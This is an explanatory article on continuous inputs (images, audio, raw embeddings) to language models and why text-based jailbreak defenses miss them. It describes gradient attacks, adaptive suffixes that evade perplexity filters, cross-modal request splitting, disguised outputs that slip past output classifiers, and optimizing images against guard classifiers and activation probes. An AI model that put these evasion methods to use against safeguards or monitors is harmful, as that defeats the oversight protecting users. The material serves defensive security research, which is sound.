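# Continuous inputs to language models and the limits of defenses built for text

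## How words, pictures and sound become inputs to a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence and predicts how it continues. Early language models read only text. Many current ones also accept images and sound, and anyone who runs a model on their own machine can feed it raw vectors of numbers. Many of the safeguards that developers use to protect these models work on text. They look for forbidden requests in a prompt, measure how odd its wording is, or rephrase it before the model reads it. Images and recordings enter the network by a different route, as continuous inputs, which are numbers that an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts. Research on image classifiers has long shown how to find small changes to such inputs that make a network fail. Whether a text safeguard helps against these changes depends on what enters the network and where.

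### From a string to rows of numbers

A small program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary that the developers chose before training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models with public weights, puts the vocabulary at 262,000 entries. The Gemma tokenizer preserves spaces and splits numbers into single digits, so the time in "The train leaves at 17:42" needs four tokens for its digits. A common word usually takes one token, and a rare name takes several. Byte-level encodings cover any remaining text, so every string can be represented as tokens.

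Each token has a number that gives its place in the vocabulary and carries no further meaning, so entries 5,017 and 5,018 need not be similar. The model uses the number only to look up a row in the embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, the vector of real numbers that represents the token inside the model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) report in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that an embedding in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has 3,840 numbers. With 262,000 vocabulary entries, the table holds about a billion numbers, which matches the size Google DeepMind lists for this part of the model. A sentence of twelve tokens thus becomes twelve rows of 3,840 numbers, and the layers that follow receive only those rows, not the letters.

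Training sets the numbers in the table. A person who types a prompt can choose only which rows the model looks up, and in what order. There are roughly 10<sup>54</sup> possible ten-token prompts, far too many to try, but they form a finite, discrete set.

### Images and sound

Most models that accept pictures have two extra parts in front of the language model, an encoder and a projector. The encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, describes the usual kind, which cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, and uses a matrix to map each list to a vector. This encoder then combines information across the vectors so that each one reflects its surroundings. The projector, often a single matrix, converts the encoder's vectors to the width of the language model's embeddings.

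*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, the previous generation. An image of 896 by 896 pixels yields a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and the projector passes 256 vectors to the language model, each summarizing a square of 56 by 56 pixels. These vectors are soft tokens, which occupy places in the sequence as ordinary tokens do but need not equal any row of the embedding table.

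Sound starts as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, software first turns the waveform into a spectrogram, which records how much energy each short slice of the recording holds at each pitch. A Mel filterbank groups the pitches into bands that are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, roughly as human hearing does. An encoder with 305 million parameters then processes the result in 40-millisecond chunks. Google DeepMind states that this encoder does no quantization, meaning that its vectors reach the language model without being rounded to entries in a list.

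*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model combines text, images and sound. The model produces vectors for search instead of generating text, but it reuses the Gemma 4 design. Text goes through the embedding table. An image goes through the vision encoder and a projector, and becomes at most 280 soft tokens by default. Sound goes through the audio encoder and its own projector, at 25 soft tokens per second. Special tokens mark where an image or a recording begins and ends. The model then joins all the rows into one $L \times d$ matrix, where $L$ is the length of the sequence and $d$ is the width of an embedding. The transformer therefore receives the same kind of input for text, images and sound, although only the rows for text have to come from a finite list.

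Some recent models drop the encoder. Gemma 4 12B maps a patch of 48 by 48 pixels in three colour channels (6,912 numbers) to an embedding using one matrix multiplication and some information about position. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes how the model treats sound similarly. It cuts the raw waveform into frames of 640 samples and turns each frame into one soft token with a linear map, so five seconds of speech become 125 soft tokens.

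Harwath and colleagues found that such a model still does the work of encoding. They kept a recording fixed, changed the accompanying text and picture, and compared the model's internal vectors for the sound. The vectors' similarity, which has a maximum of 1, stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12 of 48, so the early layers process sound largely independently of the text and picture, much as a separate encoder would.

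The audio route in this model also restricts which soft tokens a recording can produce. A linear map from 640 numbers to 3,840 can reach at most a 640-dimensional slice of the embedding space. Someone who controls the recording can move freely within that slice but cannot leave it. Writing embeddings directly into the model removes this limit, so an attack that works on raw embeddings may have no counterpart in any sound file.

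### What "continuous" means

Here, an input is continuous if its values can change in very small steps and the model's output responds to those steps in a way that lets gradients guide the search for an attack. (A gradient, explained below, shows which way to change each value.) This is looser than the mathematical definition, which requires that a quantity can take every value in some interval. No computer file meets that requirement, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Typed text fails both parts of the looser definition. Its smallest change swaps one token for another, which jumps to a different row of the table, and no gradient can be computed for a vocabulary number. Three cases are harder to classify.

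An ordinary image file stores each colour value of each pixel as one of 256 levels, so images also form a finite set. Attack algorithms often ignore this and compute with real numbers, and rounding the result back to whole levels can undo the attack. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) found this problem in 29 attack methods. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) compared attacks with and without rounding and found almost no difference for larger distortions. For very small ones, rounding sometimes returned the image to the correct class, because those attacks stop just across the border between two classes. Even so, changes of a single level can be enough. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a standard image classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Pixels count as continuous because their levels are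 ordered, with 131 slightly brighter than 130, and a gradient computed for real numbers still points the right way.

The second case is a model that converts images and sound into discrete codes. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one such family of models, from a group of Swiss institutions. An image tokenizer replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes. A second tokenizer converts each second of sound into 40 codes from a list of 4,096. The codes are additional vocabulary entries with their own rows in the embedding table, so the language model receives discrete input and processes a picture the same way it processes a sentence.

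The attacker still supplies pixels. A network inside the image tokenizer computes scores that vary smoothly with those pixels, and a selection step then keeps the code with the best score. Small pixel changes leave the code unchanged until they reach a threshold, where it switches to another. The gradient through the selection step is zero almost everywhere, so it gives a plain gradient search no direction to follow. The codes can still be unstable. Xu and colleagues mention, as an engineering detail, that running their image tokenizer in a coarser number format, which acts much like faint noise inside the network, would change 7% of the codes. Such a model's input is continuous up to the tokenizer and discrete after it, and only experiments can settle whether the codes work as a defense.

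Inkling, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines, is an intermediate case. According to Harwath and colleagues, it takes in raw pixel patches but represents sound by spectral features rounded to set levels. The rounded values still have an order, like pixel levels but unlike codes. The sound input is less continuous when the levels are coarser.

Typographic attacks, which use pictures containing readable text, need to be judged separately from attacks that use optimized pixels, although both arrive through the same encoder. A photograph of a note that reads "reply in French" arrives as pixels and becomes soft tokens, so the channel is continuous by the definition above. But the message is text, and writing it requires no gradients. The same is true of a spoken command in a recording. A program that reads text out of images could recover the note and pass it to a text classifier, whereas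 an optimized pattern of pixels may contain no words to recover.

### Gradients, budgets and projected gradient descent

Suppose an attacker can express what they want from a model as a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from some target. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each input value, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as that value increases. The attacker uses this gradient to adjust the input while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust the weights. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network compute every entry of the input gradient, about 2.4 million for the Gemma 3 image above.

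An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in this way, usually only slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why slight changes are enough. A simple case is a model that computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. If every value shifts by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the shifts add up and the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each value still changes by only $\epsilon$. For the Gemma 3 image, shifting every value by one level out of 255 changes the sum as much as moving about 9,400 values with average-sized weights across their full range. Random noise of the same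 strength has very little effect because its shifts mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. Their evidence was an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. When that step changed pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits that people could still read easily.

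Any claim about robustness needs a statement of how much the attacker may change. That limit is the perturbation budget, epsilon, and it depends on a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The maximum norm takes the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of squares:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

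The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 2.4 million values of the Gemma 3 image by one level gives a maximum norm of 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of about 6.1. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 in both norms. A defense that works for changes up to a given size in one norm may thus offer little protection in the other, and an epsilon is meaningless without its norm. Neither norm closely matches what people notice. Carlini and Wagner used both, along with a count of altered pixels, and wrote that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity.

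Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search within a budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x^t$ its current altered version, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $S$ the set of allowed perturbations. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss $L$ and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the step takes the input outside the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ returns it. The projection clips each value to within epsilon of its original value for the maximum norm, and shortens the whole perturbation to length epsilon for the Euclidean norm. To steer a model toward a particular output, the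 attacker measures the loss against that output and takes steps that lower it instead.

Such a search isn't guaranteed to find the worst input in the set. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better, which is why so many later studies use this algorithm as the basic test of a defense. A defense that passes may still fail against another kind of search.

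### Who attacks, and with what access

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) distinguish two attackers in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. A malicious user wants the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and an input that achieves this is a jailbreak. A malicious third party never talks to the model, but plants an instruction in an email, a web page or an image that the model later processes for an honest user. This is prompt injection, though usage of the term varies. A widely used taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers both "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection, according to the OECD's summary, and the indirect kind is the one that involves a third party.

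The perturbation budget, epsilon, constrains some attackers more than others. A malicious user has no one to deceive and can submit an image of pure static if static works. For this attacker, a small epsilon is a convention that researchers adopt to compare results, and a defense that holds only within that limit doesn't stop the user from making larger changes. A third party may have to get an image past a person who will look at it, in which case the changes do need to be small. This constraint is weaker when software agents fetch images that nobody views.

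Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. Anyone can do this when the weights are public, as in the Gemma family. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers and has to work out from repeated queries which changes help. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on a model that is open to inspection and then uses it on another, hoping that both share the weakness. This avoids most of the queries and doesn't require the target's weights. If no suitable model exists, an attacker can train a substitute on the target's answers, as Carlini and Wagner note. Many multimodal models give attackers partial access because they reuse a published encoder, whose weights anyone can study even when the language model is secret.

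Attackers with less access to a model usually mount weaker attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist perturbations, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack but more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Testing it only against the weaker attacks would have made it look much more robust than it was. This matters when reading the research on multimodal models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated 65 peer-reviewed works. Of these, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 partial knowledge and 9 a mixture. Images or video appear in 58 of the works and audio in only 9, so the evidence on sound is much thinner.

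Some combinations of attacker and input are rare. A third party can plant a picture or a recording almost anywhere, but cannot plant an embedding in a web page, because the model computes its own embeddings from whatever the page contains. To supply embeddings directly, an attacker must control the running model or have access to a service that accepts vectors as input.

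## What defenses on text check, and what they cannot see

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that makes a language model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The program adds a suffix of about twenty tokens to the request and keeps replacing them until the model complies. The resulting suffixes look like gibberish made of word fragments, code and punctuation. Several of the best-known text defenses appeared within months, and most of them rely on these suffixes being odd or fragile.

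### Perplexity filters

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how low the probabilities of the tokens in a text turn out to be. For a string $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter computes this number for each prompt and blocks the prompt if the number exceeds a threshold.

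Because the formula averages over the whole prompt, a long fluent request can hide a short strange suffix. Take a request of 80 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The average in the exponent is $0.8 \ln 20 + 0.2 \ln 5000 \approx 4.1$, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 60 and passes a threshold of 100. A windowed filter, such as the one in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), scores every stretch of $w$ tokens and keeps the highest score. With perplexity rewritten as a product of inverse probabilities, which gives the same number, the score is

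$$\max_{1 \le s \le n-w+1}\ \left(\prod_{i=s}^{s+w-1}\frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{1/w}$$

With windows of ten tokens, the same prompt scores about 5,000 and the filter blocks it.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested the plain and windowed perplexity filters on five models of roughly 7 billion parameters. The threshold was the highest perplexity among a standard set of harmful requests without suffixes, so that a request's subject alone would not trigger the filter. The windowed filter caught every optimized suffix, and the plain one missed 1% on a single model. On ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6% on average and the windowed one 9%, rising to 16% on the worst model. Jain and colleagues called it untenable to drop one harmless query in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts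 to further checks instead.

They then tried an adaptive attack, which searches for suffixes that both work and read smoothly. The search minimized a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

At a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter and passed the windowed one about 20% of the time, but the attack worked only about as often as the request with no suffix. Shortening the suffixes to ten tokens at the same weight raised the success rate to 52%, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% could have done both. Jain and colleagues attributed the attacker's difficulty to the search method. Swapping tokens is an inefficient way to satisfy two goals at once, and they expected a gradient search over pixels to do so quickly.

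Three years later, the filter still catches gibberish. In *GhostPrompt* (2026), it flagged almost all of Zeng, Ye and colleagues' optimized suffixes until they adapted the attack to it. Such filters do worse against fluent attacks. In *LatentBreak* (2025), a windowed filter detected suffix attacks well but missed the meaningful prompts. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a perplexity filter had no effect on three automated attacks, while a filter on the model's answers cut their success rate to 4% or less.

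*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which tried 100 jailbreak prompts on six open-weight models. The prompts read as ordinary prose and came mostly from public forums and repositories. Across 3,000 records at five thresholds, the perplexity filter never fired, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because these prompts had perplexity no higher than harmless ones. The filter's creators had already warned that it fails on human-written prompts.

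### Rewriting and scrambling the prompt

A second group of defenses changes the prompt before the model reads it. In paraphrasing, another language model rewrites the request. The rewrite keeps the meaning but rarely reproduces a gibberish suffix exactly enough for the attack to work. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase prompts. On Vicuna, an open model, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10 to 15%.

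Retokenization keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens. "Studying", normally one token, might become "study" and "ing". A suffix found for one sequence of tokens may stop working when the sequence changes. Retokenization was less effective than paraphrasing. At the best setting, it reduced the attack's success rate against Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it did not help a third model, Falcon.

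SmoothLLM is the best-known defense of this group. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that optimized suffixes are so fragile that changing a tenth of their characters at random could push the attack success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt, changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. A separate judge program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers with the majority label.

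Suppose that the random changes break the attack in any one copy with probability $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the weight above). The chance that the vote blocks the attack is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this comes to 99.4% when $\alpha = 0.8$ and 3.3% when $\alpha = 0.2$. The second figure is much worse than a single scrambled copy would achieve, because voting improves the odds only if scrambling usually works and lowers them if it usually fails.

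The scrambling worked well against the suffixes of 2023. Eight or more copies cut one attack's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 52% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Two copies were enough to cut the rate on Llama 2 to 3%. Robey and colleagues also built an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM, which did no better than the original one. With $N$ copies, the defense needs $N$ times as many model runs, and it lowers accuracy somewhat. Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with twenty copies and 5% of characters changed.

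When an attack depends on what the prompt means, small changes to its spelling leave it intact. Pratap and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 13.3% with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, which scrambles some of the prompt's characters, and 16.0% with a scheme that votes over paraphrases. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even without a defense, so the averages mainly reflect the other two. On one of these, Microsoft's Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. That increase has a p-value of about 0.03, but it was one of thirty comparisons and was not corrected for their number, so it is weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm, though there is better evidence that it failed to help.

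### Classifiers that read the prompt

A text classifier judges what a prompt asks for, so it can flag a harmful request even when the wording is fluent. Meta's Llama Guard is a family of language models fine-tuned for this task. Each model reads a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category.

Classifiers are neural networks too, and have their own adversarial inputs. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) used full access to the classifier's weights to optimize suffixes that raised the share of harmful text prompts it classified as safe from 4% to 72%. An attacker would still have to get past the protected model with the same prompt. Red-teamers at Anthropic also got past an input classifier by breaking a request into pieces and scattering them through harmless material.

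### Why an image passes these checks

All of these defenses work on strings, and the case that they fail on images, sound and raw vectors follows from that in three steps:

1. A token-level defense is a function of a string of tokens.
2. An image, a recording or a raw vector adds soft tokens to what the model reads, but adds nothing to the string.
3. So the defense either has no value for such an input, or has to skip that part and judge the typed text alone.

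The model computes some function $f(t, x)$ of the typed text $t$ and the image $x$, while the defense computes $D(t)$. If an attacker changes only $x$, $D(t)$ stays the same, however much $f(t, x)$ changes.

A perplexity filter needs a probability for each item in the sequence, but a language model assigns probabilities only to entries in its vocabulary, so a soft token has none. Retokenization can only split written text, and a paraphraser rewrites the typed sentence but leaves the image unchanged. SmoothLLM scrambles the typed text in each copy of the prompt, but every copy carries the same image. If the image makes most copies comply, the majority vote returns one of the harmful answers, even though the judge has labelled it a jailbreak. A later proposal, *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), applies the random noise to embedding vectors instead, so the noise can alter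 continuous inputs. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the injection classifiers and perplexity filters now in use work on text and do not examine pixels.

The second premise has exceptions. Apertus 1.5, described above, turns pictures into codes that are vocabulary entries, so perplexity is defined for them. The argument doesn't establish whether an attacked picture would have an unusual perplexity.

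Text classifiers can still catch some attacks that use images. If a user types a harmful request and attaches an image optimized to weaken the model's refusal, a classifier that reads the request works as well as it did before. A perplexity filter doesn't help, because the request is fluent. The classifier cannot detect the attack when the typed words are innocent and all the harmful content is in the image. Prompt injection usually takes this form, because an honest user does the typing. Even an undetected attack can fail, since the model may still refuse, and paraphrasing the typed text might stop an image from working if the attacker tuned it to one exact wording.

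### Turning the input back into text

An obvious fix is to convert the image or recording to text and run the filter on that text. If the system then passes the original input to the model, the model stays useful, but the soft tokens remain. If it passes the text instead, it removes the continuous channel into the language model but also loses whatever the text leaves out.

Extracting text from images works for typographic images but may find no words in an optimized pattern of pixels. It also misses what a picture shows without words. Chi and colleagues give the example of asking "how do I buy this" about an object in a photograph. Whether the question is harmless depends on the object, which extracting text does not identify. Attackers can exploit the same gap by splitting a request between a picture and typed text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for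 Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that such requests passed both perplexity filters and keyword checks on the extracted text.

For sound, the equivalent is a speech recognizer followed by a text classifier. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) built one from the recognizer Whisper and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model. Recognizers make mistakes, so they trained the classifier partly on sentences converted to speech and back to text. On the spoken part of their benchmark, it judged the content correctly in 93.6% of cases.

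A transcript omits everything in a recording except the words, including gunshots, screams, and whether the speaker is a child or is imitating a public figure. Kang and colleagues therefore added a second detector that works on the waveform. Together, the two detectors judged both voice and words correctly in 83.2% of the spoken cases, compared with 35.7% for Google's Gemini 3 when it judged the recordings directly. These figures don't show how often a transcript alone would be enough, because the benchmark includes only those unsafe recordings that ordinary transcript checks had missed.

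*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) offers a less selected comparison, using recordings from a video platform. Replacing the transcript with the sound improved the area under the precision-recall curve, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, by 0.041 on one set of policies and 0.003 on another. Further training on the sound improved the score more. Some of that gain may come from avoiding transcription errors rather than from tone or background noise.

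Neither comparison involved an attacker who optimizes against the guard. AudioGuard correctly judged 95.3% of a set of adversarially altered recordings, but those recordings targeted other models. A transcript contains what the recognizer extracts from a recording. The language model's own encoder may extract something else, and an attacker who targets that encoder can leave the transcript looking innocent. The recognizer is also a network with a continuous input, so an attacker who knows that network can try to control the transcript.

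Captioning covers more of the picture but has the same weakness. A captioning model might turn a photograph into "two men loading boxes into a white van", which gives a text classifier the objects and the scene. The caption would probably omit an optimized pattern on the side of the van, so the classifier couldn't check it. If the language model receives only the caption, every text defense applies again, and the pixels can influence the model only through the words they cause the captioner to write. But then the model can't answer questions about details the caption omitted, which defeats much of the purpose of accepting images.

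Raw vectors allow a more mechanical repair. For each vector $v$, the system looks up the token whose embedding $e_i$ is closest,

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_i \lVert v - e_i \rVert_2$$

and passes the resulting string to the filter. If an attacker started from real text and moved its embeddings only slightly, this recovers the text. It doesn't recover the movement. Every row of the embedding table has a region of vectors around it that all map to the same token, so an attacker can move freely inside the region while the filter receives the same harmless string. Images fare worse, because a model can use an image's soft tokens without their lying near the embeddings of words that describe it. The nearest tokens may well form nonsense, in which case a perplexity filter would block ordinary photographs too. Giving the model the nearest tokens in place of the vectors does close the gap for raw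 embeddings, and for images it throws the picture away.

The remaining option is a classifier that takes in the image itself, such as Llama Guard 3 Vision. It can check the input that text defenses miss, but optimized changes to the image can fool it, just as they can fool the model it protects. Chi and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the images in 100 harmful conversations, with full access to the classifier. When classifying the prompts, it labeled 21% safe before the attack and 70% after changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value. With no limit on the changes, it labeled 82% safe. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that small perturbations can also make such guards flag harmless images.

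### Checking the answer

A language model normally outputs text even when its input is an image or a raw vector, so a classifier can still check the output. An attacker who wants forbidden instructions must get the model to write them, which puts the harmful content in the text the classifier checks.

Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on the same conversations before and after altering the images. It classified 6% of the model's harmful responses as safe before the attack, 22% when pixel changes were limited to 8 levels, and 27% when they were unlimited. The attack was stronger than most real ones because each image was optimized using the harmful response, and a real attacker would not normally see a response that the system had blocked. The increase is still large, and it was possible because this classifier takes in the image along with the response. An altered image cannot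 directly affect a classifier that reads only the response, and Chi and colleagues recommend adding text-only checks where safety is critical.

A classifier that reads only the response can miss a harmful answer that the model has disguised, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows for text. The paper, from Anthropic, studies classifiers trained on synthetic data to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers got past an output-only classifier by having the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words specified in the prompt. Such an answer may look innocent to anyone who has not read the prompt. Disguise also makes the model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind cut its accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

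Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. Red-teamers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to it, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the older, separate input and output classifiers. At the older rate they would have found about four, so the difference is only weak evidence that the new design is better. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute, though later versions reduced this sharply.

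This improvement is harder to use with images. If the key to a disguised answer is in a picture, a classifier that ignores the picture lacks the context it needs, but letting the classifier read the picture gives the attacker a continuous input to optimize. A caption or extracted text might supply some of the context with less risk, within the limits described above.

Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier also has to stop a harmful answer before the useful part appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the report on the earlier Anthropic system, examined 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, mostly early enough to prevent a significant leak.

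Output checks help less against prompt injection. If a planted instruction makes an assistant recommend a certain product or forward a file, the output may contain nothing that a classifier for dangerous content would flag. The harm is that the user never asked for it, which a checker can detect only if it knows what the user did ask for. Output checks are also harder to apply when a model answers in speech or pictures, because a text checker can't read that output directly. It must be transcribed or checked by a separate classifier.

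Some recent defenses also monitor the model's internal activations. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe screens all traffic with a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations as the model processes input and generates output. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. A probe doesn't need text, and soft tokens influence the activations just as ordinary tokens do, so a probe can in principle detect the effect of an image that text filters would miss. But the activations also vary smoothly with the pixels, and an attacker who has the weights of both the model and the probe can add the probe's score to the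 loss when optimizing the image.

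## Why continuous inputs are easier to search

A developer could give soft tokens a score of their own. Perplexity has no meaning for them, but a second network could learn what embeddings ordinary photographs and recordings produce, and return a high number for anything unusual. Such a filter would have a value for every input, so it would no longer skip the image. There is a separate argument that it would still be weak against an attacker with access to gradients:

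1. Text defenses hold up partly because searching over strings of tokens is slow and unreliable.
2. Continuous inputs let an attacker search by gradient descent, which is fast and reliable.
3. So the attacker could find an input that achieves the attack and also gets a good score from the filter.

The trouble that Jain and colleagues had in adapting suffixes to their perplexity filter fits the first premise.

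### A toy case

Suppose a model reads a single embedding with two numbers, $e = (e_1, e_2)$. The attack succeeds if $e_1 + 2e_2$ is at least 3, and a detector lets the input through if $e_1 - e_2$ is at most 0. The vocabulary has three tokens.

| Input | $e_1 + 2e_2$ (needs 3 or more) | $e_1 - e_2$ (needs 0 or less) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | fails both |
| Token (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | fails the target |
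| Token (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | fails the target |
| Free vector (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | meets both |

An attacker who can only choose tokens has none left to try, but one who can supply any vector can choose from a wedge of the plane with its corner at (1, 1), and can use gradients to find a vector that works. The gradient of the attack score is (1, 2) everywhere. Starting from the token (1, 0), the shortest way to a score of 3 is to move 0.89 in that direction, to (1.4, 0.8). The detector blocks this point because its detector score, 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, is above 0. The attacker can also use the gradient of the detector's score to find the closest vector that meets both conditions. That vector is (1, 1), at a distance of 1, which is about 12% further than the attacker would have to move without the detector.

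The detector does not hinder an attacker who starts from the token (0, 1). A move of length 0.45 leads to (0.2, 1.4), which meets both conditions. That vector is still closer to (0, 1) than to any other token, so a system that replaces each vector with its nearest token would undo the attack. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that in real models, too, optimized vectors usually stop working once they are moved to the nearest tokens.

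The third step of the argument establishes only that the attacker *could* pass the filter. In the toy case, the attacker would fail if the detector blocked every input with $e_1 + 2e_2$ above 2. No vector could then meet both conditions, because the attacker would have to raise the quantity that the detector limits. *MEMSAD* (2026), which proposes a detector for poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory, relies on a link of this kind, called gradient coupling, to stop attackers who can choose vectors freely. A score for how ordinary an image looks has no obvious link to what the image makes a language model do. In work on image classifiers, attackers have fooled a classifier and its detector at the same time, which is more reason to doubt that such a score would stop an attacker.

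The toy case exaggerates how much discrete inputs limit an attacker, because it has only one position and real prompts have dozens. If the model added up the embeddings of two tokens, using (0, 1) twice would give scores of 4 and −2 and meet both conditions. In a long prompt, a working combination of tokens may well exist, but the attacker has to find it.

### How hard the search over tokens is

A recent proof in *MEMSAD* considers an attacker who wants to plant a text that an agent will retrieve for a certain query, while keeping the text's anomaly score below a threshold. This problem is NP-hard when the attacker has to choose tokens, meaning that no efficient method is known that solves every case. It becomes much easier when the attacker can choose any vectors. The encoder in the proof is built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network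 divides its input space into regions and is linear inside each one. Within a region, the attacker's conditions have straight boundaries, as in the toy case, and finding the smallest change that meets them is a convex problem that computers solve quickly. However, the result covers only one region at a time, and a large network has too many regions to check them all.

The other proof concerns prompts in general. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any token prompt of limited length can bring a transformer's loss on a task down to a given value. This holds even when the task is a single question with a single desired answer. An attacker has a similar goal, which is to find text that makes the model give one particular reply.

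Yu and colleagues also show that token prompts can do less than free embeddings (soft prompts). For some sets of questions, token prompts of limited length cannot steer any transformer with fixed weights to every possible set of answers. Earlier work had shown that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite set of examples. As *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) points out, a token prompt has to match the embeddings of real words, so the best free embeddings are always at least as good as the best token prompt.

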